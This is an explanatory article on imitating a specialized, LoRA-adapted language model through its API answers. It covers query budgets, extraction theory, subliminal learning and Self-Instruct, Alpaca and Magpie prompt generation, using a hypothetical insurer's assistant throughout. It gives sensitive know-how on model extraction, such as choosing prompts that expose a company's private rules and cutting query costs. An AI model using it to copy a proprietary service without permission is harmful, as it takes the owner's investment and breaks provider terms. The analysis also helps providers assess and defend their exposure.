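# Choosing prompts and counting queries when imitating a specialized language model

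## How a specialized model is imitated through its answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A specialized language model is one that someone has trained further for a particular domain, task or manner of answering, such as handling insurance claims. Companies often offer specialized models as a service. The customer sends a prompt and gets text back, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay on the company's machines.

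Anyone with ordinary access to a model can send it prompts, record its answers and train a second model to answer the same way. This is called imitation, distillation or, mostly when the owner has not agreed, model extraction. It is routine when the owner permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and notes that the leading laboratories distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Providers' terms usually bar distillation without permission. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids building competing models from its output and "model extraction or stealing attacks", with an exception for, among other things, fine-tuning OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also ban using output to build competing models.

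The target model is the model behind the service. Papers also call it the victim or teacher. The student, or surrogate, is the model that learns from the target's answers. The imitator is the person or organization that queries the target and trains the student.

### A public base and a private adapter

Most services build a specialized model by adapting a public pretrained model to their task, according to *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The public model, whose weights anyone can download, is called the base model. Fine-tuning means continuing its training on examples of the desired behavior. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A cheaper method keeps the base model fixed and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

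The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base multiplies by a weight matrix W, the specialized model multiplies by

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that.

A small change also tends to leave the model's other abilities intact. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned the new domain less well but better preserved the base model's performance on other tasks. So a target built with LoRA probably still resembles its public base on many tasks outside its specialty.

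Anyone can download the base model, so the company has no reason to hide it. The company paid for the adapter, which embodies task data, training investment and proprietary capability, according to Li, Ma and Yan (2026) in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. Their system keeps the adapter encrypted until it reaches a hardware-isolated part of a cloud processor, so that even the cloud operator cannot read it. They exclude extraction through legitimate answers from their threat model, presumably because the customer has to be able to read those answers.

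### Four steps

Imitation has four steps: obtaining prompts, querying the target, training the student, and evaluating the result. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these steps to organize a benchmark of extraction methods.

**Obtaining prompts.** A language model can write the prompts, usually by expanding a handful of example questions, called seeds, as Alpaca's builders did in 2023. The imitator can also take prompts from people, in the form of logged conversations, exam questions or public datasets. A third method is active selection, in which the imitator chooses each new batch by estimating how much it will teach the student. The batch often comes from a pool, a fixed collection of candidate prompts. These methods can be combined, for example by selecting from a pool that includes prompts written by a model.

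**Querying the target.** A query is one prompt sent to the target together with the answer returned. The query budget, B, is the number of queries the imitator can make or afford. The product of this step is a dataset:

D = {(x_i, f(x_i))}, i = 1 to B

where x_i is the i-th prompt, f is the target and f(x_i) is its answer.

How much an imitator can learn depends on what the service returns. In the text-only threat model of Liu and colleagues, the imitator may know the service's field and the model family behind it, but sees no weights, gradients, internal states, token probabilities or private training data. Many services reveal more. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access for models that generate text: scores for every possible next token, scores for the top few, one score for the whole answer, and the final text alone.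 The paper's method compares a service's outputs with those of the public base model to infer what kind of adapter the service uses. It often succeeded with full scores on classification tasks, but did little better than guessing with freely generated text.

Xie and colleagues studied joint training arrangements in which a data owner sees intermediate results from the provider's model. From the internal representations of 32 examples, the data owner could fit a copy that agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. From logits, the raw scores behind a prediction, agreement was about 94%. The targets were classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, a small model by current standards, and the data owner knew the adapter's shape and placement. These figures don't apply to a service that returns only text, where each answer contains much less information about the weights and the choice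 of prompts matters more.

**Training the student.** The imitator now looks for the student whose answers on the collected prompts come closest to the target's. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write this as a minimization. With g for the student, it is

g* = argmin over g of Σ L(g(x_i), f(x_i)), summed over i = 1 to B

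where L measures the discrepancy between two answers. When the answers are text, L is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the target's answer, added up token by token. A student that already finds the target's answer likely has a small loss. One that finds it surprising has a large loss, and training shifts its weights until the answer becomes more likely.

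The student in this setting is also a base model, often with its own adapter. The imitator wants to reproduce the behavior of the company's model, which many different sets of weights can produce. Training does not recover the company's adapter, and strictly speaking it could not. Yao and colleagues point out that LoRA's two matrices are not unique, because multiplying B by any invertible matrix R and A by the inverse of R leaves the product BA unchanged.

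**Evaluating the result.** The imitator, or a researcher acting as one, gives the student prompts that are not in D and scores its answers.

### What specialization changes

In the classic version of the problem, the student has to learn everything the target can do from scratch. If the target was built from a public base model, most of that work is already done. As Yao and colleagues put it, the unknown is then a compact difference from a model that the imitator can run itself.

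Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how small such a difference can be. They had the chat version of Llama 2, an openly available model, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in the answers, they checked how highly the untuned base model ranked the chat version's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three.

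Those numbers somewhat overstate how closely the base model matches the tuned one. The base was continuing the tuned model's own words at every position, and the differences clustered near the start of the answer, where a single token can determine the rest. The tuned models were also general assistants, whose training mostly changed their style. A specialist that has learned new facts or rules may well differ more from its base. Still, the student could have written most of what the target writes before making any queries.

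Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a public base model on several years of its own claims decisions and offers the result to its agents as an assistant. An imitator asks the assistant what a deductible is, and it answers that a deductible is the amount the customer pays on a claim before the insurer pays anything. The public base model gives the same answer in nearly the same words. The student's loss on this pair is therefore close to zero before training starts, and the imitator has used a query on a pair that teaches the student almost nothing.

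Next the imitator describes a claim in which a pipe behind a kitchen wall leaked for three weeks before the customer noticed, and asks whether the policy covers the floor. The base replies that this depends on the policy and that many insurers exclude gradual leaks. The assistant replies that a hidden leak counts as sudden damage if the customer reports it within 30 days of finding it, that the insurer pays for the floor but not for the pipe, and that the agent should ask for a plumber's report. The base contains none of this information, so the loss on this reply is large and is concentrated on the words that describe the company's practice.

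The useful prompts are those on which the target and the public base answer differently. One such answer is rarely enough to determine a rule. If the assistant had approved the claim without mentioning the 30 days, the imitator would have needed several more claims with different dates to find the limit. A rule that governs one claim in a thousand comes up only about once in a thousand random questions about claims.

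Some published measurements fit the example. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) compared a model's token choices before and after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two answers, and found that changed tokens were more common on prompts from the tuning domain than on others. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and tuned models diverge more where the base is uncertain. The base gave its most likely token a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions that tuning had changed. This suggests that an imitator could guess where the target will differ by running the base alone, without querying the target. The guess would fail where the base is confident but the company has its own practices, and in a specialized model those may be the most valuable cases.

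The imitator can also send the same prompts to both models and compare the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this with 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model then describes each difference and groups those that recur. The method needs only the text of the answers.

All of this assumes that the imitator starts from the same base model as the target. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on image classifiers with LoRA adapters, at 10,000 queries each. On flower photographs, the target was 98.7% accurate. A student built on the same base reached 93.7% with the simpler of the paper's two methods, and a student built on a different base reached 59.3%. The abstract reports a success rate (the student's accuracy as a share of the target's) of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but in the detailed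 results that figure belongs to a student with the same base as the target. The best result with a different base is 76.09%. The exact gap may not hold for text, but a company that names its base model gives imitators useful information.

### Capability and fidelity

A student can do the task well without giving the same answers as the target. Capability is how well the student does the task, usually measured as accuracy against correct answers. Fidelity is how closely the student's answers match the target's, including the target's wrong answers. For a task with one answer per prompt, capability is the share of test prompts x on which the student's answer g(x) equals the true answer, and fidelity is the share on which g(x) equals the target's answer f(x).

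If the insurer's assistant wrongly rejects a certain kind of storm claim, a student that also rejects it gains fidelity but loses capability. If the target is right on 90% of prompts, a student that is always right can match it on at most 90%. A student that matches that target on 95% of prompts must be right on at least 85%, because it can differ from the target's correct answers on at most 5% of prompts.

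The distinction between accuracy and fidelity goes back to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), which ties it to motive. Someone who wants the service without paying for it cares about accuracy. Someone who wants a stand-in for reconnaissance, such as searching for the target's weak points in private, needs fidelity. A stricter goal, functional equivalence, requires the same output on every input, and learning from answers does not achieve it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the adversary had all of the target's training data and settings and still reached a fidelity of only 93.4%. A language model that picks its words partly at random does not match its own answers from one run to the next, so a fidelity score for free text means little unless it is compared with how closely the target matches itself.

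For free text, researchers need a less strict measure than exact agreement. Liu and colleagues use BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing numerical representations of their words. In their benchmark, at 1,000 queries, a method called Model Leeching produced a student with an average accuracy of 61.05%, within a tenth of a point of the best of six methods, but the lowest fidelity, 0.073. The method with the highest fidelity, 0.349, had an accuracy of 59.10%. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the training text. Model Leeching keeps only the parsed answer and drops the wording around it, so its student learns to solve the tasks without learning to sound like the target. That makes the student a competitor to a company that sells correct decisions, but hardly a copy of a model sold for its distinctive manner of answering.

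### Queries, tokens and dollars

Papers mostly report the query budget, but providers that charge by usage commonly count tokens, and often charge more for answer tokens than for prompt tokens. The cost of a given number of queries therefore depends on the length of the answers. For example, at invented prices of $1 per million prompt tokens and $5 per million answer tokens, 10,000 queries with 200 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each answer cost $27. If each answer is instead a worked solution of 20,000 tokens, the same queries cost $1,002.

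The budget also does not always equal the number of training examples. In the more elaborate version of StolenLoRA, the student also trains on generated pictures that the imitator never sends to the target, with labels taken from the descriptions used to generate them. Yao and colleagues count every call to the target, including calibration calls made before any student exists, so their budget can exceed the number of training examples. Two studies can therefore report the same B but have queried the target quite different numbers of times. The fee also excludes what the imitator spends on writing prompts, discarding bad answers and training the student.

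## What theory says about the number of queries

For simple models, the number of queries has an exact answer. A logistic regression model weighs d input features, adds a constant and turns the sum into a probability:

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A logistic regression model, σ(w·x + β), has d + 1 unknown numbers: the d weights in w and the constant β. If the service returns the probability, each query gives one linear equation in the unknowns, because σ can be inverted, and d + 1 independent inputs determine them all. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used this method to copy its test models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The inputs could be random, and the amount of data used to train the target made no difference.

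The equations for more complicated models are not linear, but the number of parameters was still a good guide to how many queries were needed. One query per parameter was enough to copy logistic models with several classes perfectly. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters needed somewhat more. The student agreed with it on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125, or five per parameter.

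These counts apply when the service returns probabilities. When it returned only the winning class, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries. Exact recovery may then be impossible, since *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that some networks contain neurons that even an exponential number of queries cannot recover. An imitator who only wants to copy the model's behavior doesn't need exact recovery.

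The number of queries needed to recover one part of a language model, its final matrix, is also known exactly. To score the next token, the model multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by this fixed matrix, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. However many prompts the imitator sends, at most h of the resulting lists of logits are linearly independent. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, collected slightly more than 2,048 such lists from Pythia-1.4B, an open model, and found that h was 2,048. The same method recovered the final matrix of two older OpenAI models, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to hinder it. For a specialized model, recovering the final matrix helps little anyway, because an imitator who knows the public base model probably already has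 that matrix or something close to it.

Nobody has a count like this for a whole language model that returns text. If a company adapts 100 matrices of the size used in the earlier LoRA example, the adapter has about 13 million parameters. That number is a poor estimate of how many queries imitation takes, because a text answer doesn't give a numerical equation to solve for the parameters, many different adapters behave alike, and the student already has the base model's abilities.

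### Choosing the questions

The insurer's assistant in the earlier example pays for a hidden leak only if the customer reports it within 30 days. Suppose the imitator knows that the limit is between 1 and 365 days. If it asks about days at random, it needs about 550 questions on average, because it can't be sure of the limit until it has asked about both day 30 and day 31. If it starts in the middle and halves the range after each answer, it needs nine questions.

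Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such savings. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) observed that an active learner that can create its own inputs can also extract a model from a service, using the same number of queries. Their standard example is a classifier that divides a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Reaching an error rate of ε takes roughly d/ε random examples, but under some assumptions about the data, an active learner needs about d·log(1/ε). With d = 100 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples against about 500.

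Halving the range saves queries only because the imitator already knows that a limit exists and that it concerns days. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) raises the related objection that much of the apparent efficiency in published extraction results comes from data the imitator already had, and that research on active learning reports smaller savings in comparable settings.

### Low-rank language models

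*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) contains the theorem whose setting is closest to a service that returns only text. The paper treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of T tokens from a vocabulary of O tokens. Each position in the text has a table with a column for every possible beginning and a row for every possible continuation, and each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if none of these tables has a rank above S. S numbers are then enough to summarize any beginning and predict the probability of every continuation. Hidden Markov models with S hidden states, a much older and simpler kind of language model, have this property.

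Liu and Moitra assume conditional queries, in which the imitator chooses any beginning and receives one random continuation. Text services offer nearly this, but many probably won't let a customer write the first half of the model's answer. The algorithm looks for a small set of beginnings, at most S per position, whose continuations it can mix to approximate those of almost all other beginnings. With probability 1 − η, its copy is within η of the target in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of texts.

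The algorithm is efficient in the sense that its query count and running time grow polynomially, not exponentially, in S, O, T and 1/η. But the theorem does not give the exponents. With a vocabulary of O = 100,000 tokens and answers of T = 1,000 tokens, a query count proportional to O × T would be 100 million, while one proportional to (O × T)² would be 10^16. The rank of a deployed model is also unknown.

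The standard of success is also much stricter than a commercial imitator needs. The paper's method achieves an error of η over a whole text of T tokens by keeping the error on each next token below η/T. For η = 0.1 and T = 1,000, this limit is 0.0001. Estimating a probability near one half that precisely takes about 25 million samples, all continuing the same opening text.

The theorem shows that choosing prompts can make a hard problem tractable. An efficient algorithm can learn every hidden Markov model using conditional queries, but researchers believe that none can do so from random samples alone.

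Real language models are approximately low-rank in a related sense. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built similar tables from logits and found that low-rank tables approximate them well across a wide range of models. They could also continue a prompt by combining a small model's logits on nonsense prompts, although finding the combination required some queries that contained the real prompt.

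Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) then proved a learning guarantee for such models in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. The theorem assumes access to logits and requires the approximation error to fall as a large inverse power of the rank. In the model they measured, the error fell as roughly the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold, so this theorem doesn't give a usable query budget either.

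### How often a prompt reaches the specialty

Simple arithmetic is more useful for estimating real budgets. If a share p of prompts brings out the specialized behavior, collecting m useful examples takes about m/p queries. For 1,000 useful examples, that is 50,000 queries if p is 2% and 2,000 if p is 50%. At the invented prices used earlier for short answers, those queries would cost $135 and $5.40, respectively.

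The value of p depends on the prompts as much as on the target. Questions about water damage often involve the insurer's rules, while questions about cooking almost never do. An imitator who knows the field can therefore save more by asking better questions than by finding a cheaper service. Active selection is an attempt to raise p during collection.

Rare behaviors are a separate problem. If a behavior appears in a fraction p of prompts, the chance that N random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. When a behavior appears once in 1,000 prompts, 1,000 queries miss it about 37% of the time, and 3,000 queries miss it about 5% of the time. If the company's model has 100 such behaviors, 1,000 queries will miss about 37 of them on average. Reducing that average to one takes about 4,600 queries.

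This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws, but real collections contain repetition. If a source never produces a certain kind of claim, p is zero for that claim and more queries from the same source won't help. A student that lacks a rule needed for one prompt in 1,000 loses at most 0.1 percentage points on a test with the same mix of prompts, so a good average score doesn't show that it has learned a company's rarest rules, which may be the expensive ones.

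### Learning from unrelated answers

The m/p formula treats every prompt outside the specialty as worthless. Subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, casts some doubt on this. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), Cloud's team gave a model a trait, such as a favorite animal, and had it write unrelated material, such as number sequences. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on the rest, and the student still picked up the trait.

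The reproduction used 10,000 examples per student. One target was a copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B prompted to favor Donald Trump. A student trained on its output mentioned Trump in about 78% of answers about favorite politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on the unprompted model's output. The effect was uneven, as the student named some animals less often after training, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

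Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core. Target and student start from the same weights, and specialization has since moved the target's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of how strongly each output on the imitator's prompts responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, and the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the target's own change is proportional to

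Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's first step is partly in the direction the target moved if the two models' outputs differ at all on those prompts, whatever the prompts are about.

The guarantee covers only one small step from shared starting weights, and it concerns the target's change as a whole, so it doesn't ensure that the student acquires any particular part of that change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student was trained only on random noise, to match three outputs that had no assigned meaning, yet it reached 55% accuracy on digits, where guessing gives 10%. The training steps pointed only very slightly towards the digit task, but when the researchers removed that component, accuracy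 fell to 10%.

Zhang and Chen's experiment with ordinary networks is less encouraging for an imitator. They trained a target to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and trained a student to match only the target's answers about digits. A student with a very narrow network made the same mistake 41% as often as the target. Less of the confusion transferred with wider networks, and almost none with convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Changing a model's skill at one task can leave its answers on another almost unchanged, so a student can learn almost nothing about the change from those answers.

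In language models, the effect can extend to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the target was better than its base model at counting letters. A student trained from the same base on the target's answers to unrelated general instructions also improved, while a control student stayed at the base model's score of 26.6%. The student learned only from the text of the answers, without probabilities. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences also pass through paraphrases of ordinary prose, even when the prose contradicts them.

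Researchers disagree about how much transfer depends on a shared base. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that identical starting weights are necessary, because the student has to link the same quirks in the output to the same internal tendency. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and sizes, which rules out a strict requirement. A different base still weakens the effect a great deal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

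The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning produced no effect in three models. LoRA produced one, but only with an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent failed, although it is the method the theorem describes. The push that the theorem guarantees can evidently be too small to notice, so the theorem alone does not explain the results in language models.

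These experiments transferred preferences and simple skills, so any conclusion about a company's specialized model is an inference. If the student starts from the target's own base, prompts outside the specialty probably still teach it something. They may pass on tendencies that affect every answer, such as tone or caution, in which case m/p somewhat overstates the number of queries needed. But they look like a poor way to learn a 30-day limit, since the experiments used between 10,000 and a million examples to transfer preferences that one direct question would have revealed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also cites a finding that a trait appears only when the training and test prompts share some context, which would further limit what such prompts pass on. The insurer's main exposure is still the assistant's answers about claims.

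### From bounds to budgets

Except for the simplest models, these results don't give a minimum number of queries. Each theorem states how many queries are enough for one algorithm. A better algorithm, or a student model that starts from the right base model, may need far fewer, so a company cannot use a polynomial bound to set a safe limit on how many queries a customer may make. The theorems also don't account for what the base model can already do.

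The coverage formula gives numbers only once someone has measured p. The company can do that easily by comparing its own model with the public base on a sample of prompts. The number of useful examples a student needs, m, is also unknown, and the only way to find it is to train students at different query budgets.

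## Prompts written by a language model: Self-Instruct, Alpaca and later builds

An imitator who has no customer questions to send can have a language model write some. The standard method comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions without a large set of human-written examples. GPT-3, which could continue text but hardly follow instructions, wrote tasks and answers and was then trained on both. Imitators also had a model write the tasks, but sent them to the target model for answers.

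### The Self-Instruct loop

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. These formed the initial pool. The loop then works like this:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two written by the model in earlier rounds. Show them to the model as examples and have it write new ones.
2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
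3. Have the model write an input for the instruction and then an answer. For classification tasks, reverse the order. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task about spotting grammar errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.
4. Discard instructions that are too similar to one already in the pool, and those with words such as "image" or "graph", which a text model usually can't handle.
5. Add the rest to the pool and start again.

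The similarity test is ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is

2L / (m + n)

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

Self-Instruct's loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-answer pairs. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, the answer was acceptable in 58%, and all three were right in only 54%.

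The wrong answers matter little to an imitator, because the target model answers the prompts itself. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer the same prompts, the model trained on its answers did 10% better in human ratings. Unsuitable inputs are still a problem, though probably a smaller one with current generators than with GPT-3. Adding more prompts of the same kind also began to help less fairly early. Human ratings almost leveled off after 16,000 instructions, and gains on a benchmark of standard language tasks flattened after a few hundred.

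### One round for the insurer

Suppose the imitator of the insurer's assistant writes 30 seed questions about claims and has a public model extend the list. One seed is "Decide whether the policy covers a floor damaged by a hidden pipe leak." The model writes four new instructions:

- "Decide whether the policy covers a ceiling damaged by a hidden roof leak." It shares 11 words with the seed, in order, and both have 13 words. The score is 22/26, or 0.85, so the filter discards it.
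- "Would a homeowner be reimbursed for a ruined floor after a concealed plumbing leak?" It shares only four words with the seed and scores 0.30, so it stays.
- "Estimate the repair cost from this picture of a dented car door." The word "picture" rules it out.
- "List the documents a customer needs to report a stolen bicycle." Nothing in the pool resembles it, so it stays.

The assistant answers the two that are left, and both join the pool, which now has 32 instructions.

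This filter is a poor fit for a specialized target. It kept a reworded copy of the seed and discarded the question about the roof, although an insurer may well treat roofs and pipes differently. It would also discard one of two questions that differ only in whether the customer reported the leak after 20 days or 40, and the imitator needs both to find the 30-day limit. The original method partly avoids this problem because one instruction can have several inputs with different dates, and the filter removes an input only if it exactly repeats another. A build that writes one input per instruction can't vary the dates this way.

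### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues), a Stanford project released in March 2023, adapted Self-Instruct to train a student model, LLaMA 7B, to imitate a target model, text-davinci-003. LLaMA 7B has seven billion parameters, and Meta had recently made its weights available to researchers.

The Alpaca team started from the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct but simplified the loop. It dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks, asked for 20 instructions in a single request and collected one answer for each. The target therefore wrote the prompts as well as the answers. The 52,000 training pairs cost under $500, or about a cent each. At up to 20 instructions per request, they required at least 2,600 requests, so 52,000 is the number of pairs, not requests. Training took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost under $100.

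Five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which answer. They used everyday tasks that the Self-Instruct researchers had collected, such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

This famous result is weak evidence that Alpaca matched its target. With 179 decided comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built Alpaca, and they chose the better answer in each pair without measuring how closely Alpaca's answers resembled the target's.

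The comparison also left out LLaMA before training, so it can't show how much of the student's ability came from text-davinci-003 and how much it already had. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that "much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA". Short everyday tasks also hide gaps in knowledge. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up even more than text-davinci-003 did. For instance, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

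The team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms barred competing models. They took the public demo down in less than a week.

The main problem with using Alpaca as a guide for a specialized target is that what Alpaca had to learn was easy. Nearly every prompt shows a student how to carry out a request instead of merely continuing the text, so p in the coverage formula was close to 1. For an insurer's rule about late reports, p is much lower, and a budget that was enough for Alpaca may be far too small.

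### Harder prompts, conversations and no seeds

Later builds changed how the prompts are generated. Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), makes them harder. *WizardLM* started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds, choosing one of six operations at random each time. Five of these make a prompt more demanding, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step. The sixth produces a new, rarer prompt in the same domain. To keep the difficulty from jumping, the rewriting prompt allows only 10 to 20 extra words.

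The process produced 250,000 instructions and took 624,000 requests. Each rewritten prompt took three requests, presumably to rewrite it, check it and answer it, so only about a third of the requests produced a training answer. The builders then trained a student on 70,000 of the examples and compared it with Vicuna, a student trained on 70,000 conversations shared by real users. Human judges gave the new student a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the builders' own test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. The builders had designed their test to contain more hard prompts, which probably helped a student trained on hard prompts, and Vicuna's test has only 80 questions.

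Adding constraints to prompts should suit a specialized target, because company rules often depend on details. A question about a hidden leak is more useful if it includes when the customer found the leak and when they reported it. But one of Evol-Instruct's filters would have to be removed. It drops a prompt if the answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, on the theory that the model struggled with it. The filter would drop a prompt answered with "Sorry, we don't cover leaks reported after 30 days", even though that answer states the company's rule.

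*Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives ChatGPT a seed question and has it write both sides of a conversation about it. With seeds from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow, this produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100. The researchers then switched to the medical domain just by replacing the seeds with questions from MedQuAD, a medical dataset. This produced another 47,000 dialogues, which they used to train a healthcare version of the student.

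In self-chat, ChatGPT wrote a whole transcript at once, and its replies were shorter than when it answered one message at a time. When Xu and colleagues had it answer each message separately, the turns in the Quora dialogues became about four times as long on average. An imitator who trains on self-chat transcripts is copying the target's simulation of a conversation, which may differ from how the target behaves in a real one.

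*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without seed examples. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn, so an open model given only that marker writes what a user might plausibly say. Repeating this with two versions of Llama 3 produced four million prompts with answers, at $0.12 to $1.10 per 1,000. Almost all the computing time went into the answers. The smaller model took about an hour and a half to write its three million prompts and 50 hours to answer them.

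Over half of the prompts from the larger model asked for information, and few required reasoning. Students trained on them were weak at mathematics. The researchers added 150,000 prompts on mathematics, code and reasoning, and the student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 47.9% to 63.1%. To get these prompts, they wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling the model that it was a chatbot for a particular domain and describing what its users might ask.

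An imitator could do the same with insurance. Magpie requires control over the exact text that enters the model, which a public model allows but a hosted service often doesn't. The prompts would then reflect what a general model associates with insurance, which may differ from what the company's customers ask about.

### Repetition and drift

A generator that starts each request with a blank context can't avoid repeating its earlier output. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect by asking GPT-5 mini for 200 batches of five items. For exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, 34% of the items in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of items from the first 50. The figure was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas. A specialized domain probably resembles the exam questions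 more than the packaging ideas, since it has a limited number of standard topics.

Discarding near-duplicates necessarily brought the figure to zero, because the filter and the measurement used the same threshold. The number of items that survive is a better test. With filters alone, 845 of 1,000 exam questions survived. The number rose to 919 when the researchers also rewrote the request each time to list recent items and point out neglected categories. The procedure cost about $0.50 per 1,000 candidates. An imitator who filters prompts before querying the target pays only the generator's price for duplicates. Alpaca's builders paid the target's price for the duplicates they discarded, because the target wrote the prompts.

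Alpaca's batches of 20 may have helped with variety as well as cost. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one example with requests for 20. The batches of 20 had 25% to 28% less repetitive phrasing, and classifiers trained on them performed better overall.

Drift is harder to fix than repetition because every prompt can be new and still concern something the public model already does well. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, studied models that write their own training questions. After such training, a Llama 3 model got better at skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra. The researchers attribute this to generators writing too many questions of the kind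 they can already answer.

They also compared Self-Instruct questions with human-written ones on four reasoning benchmarks, with a stronger model checking both sets of answers. Human questions raised the average scores of three small models by 0.8 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 for Self-Instruct. These models were improving themselves, so the result applies to imitation only by analogy. But if the public base writes the prompts, they will probably cluster where the base is already competent and its answers are more likely to agree with the target's. One remedy is to steer the generator with the student's errors, which is a form of active selection.

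Generated examples also tend to be easier to learn than human-written ones. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) found this for most sets of model-written examples on two classification tasks, even when the request mentioned difficulty, but not on a task about sentence structure.

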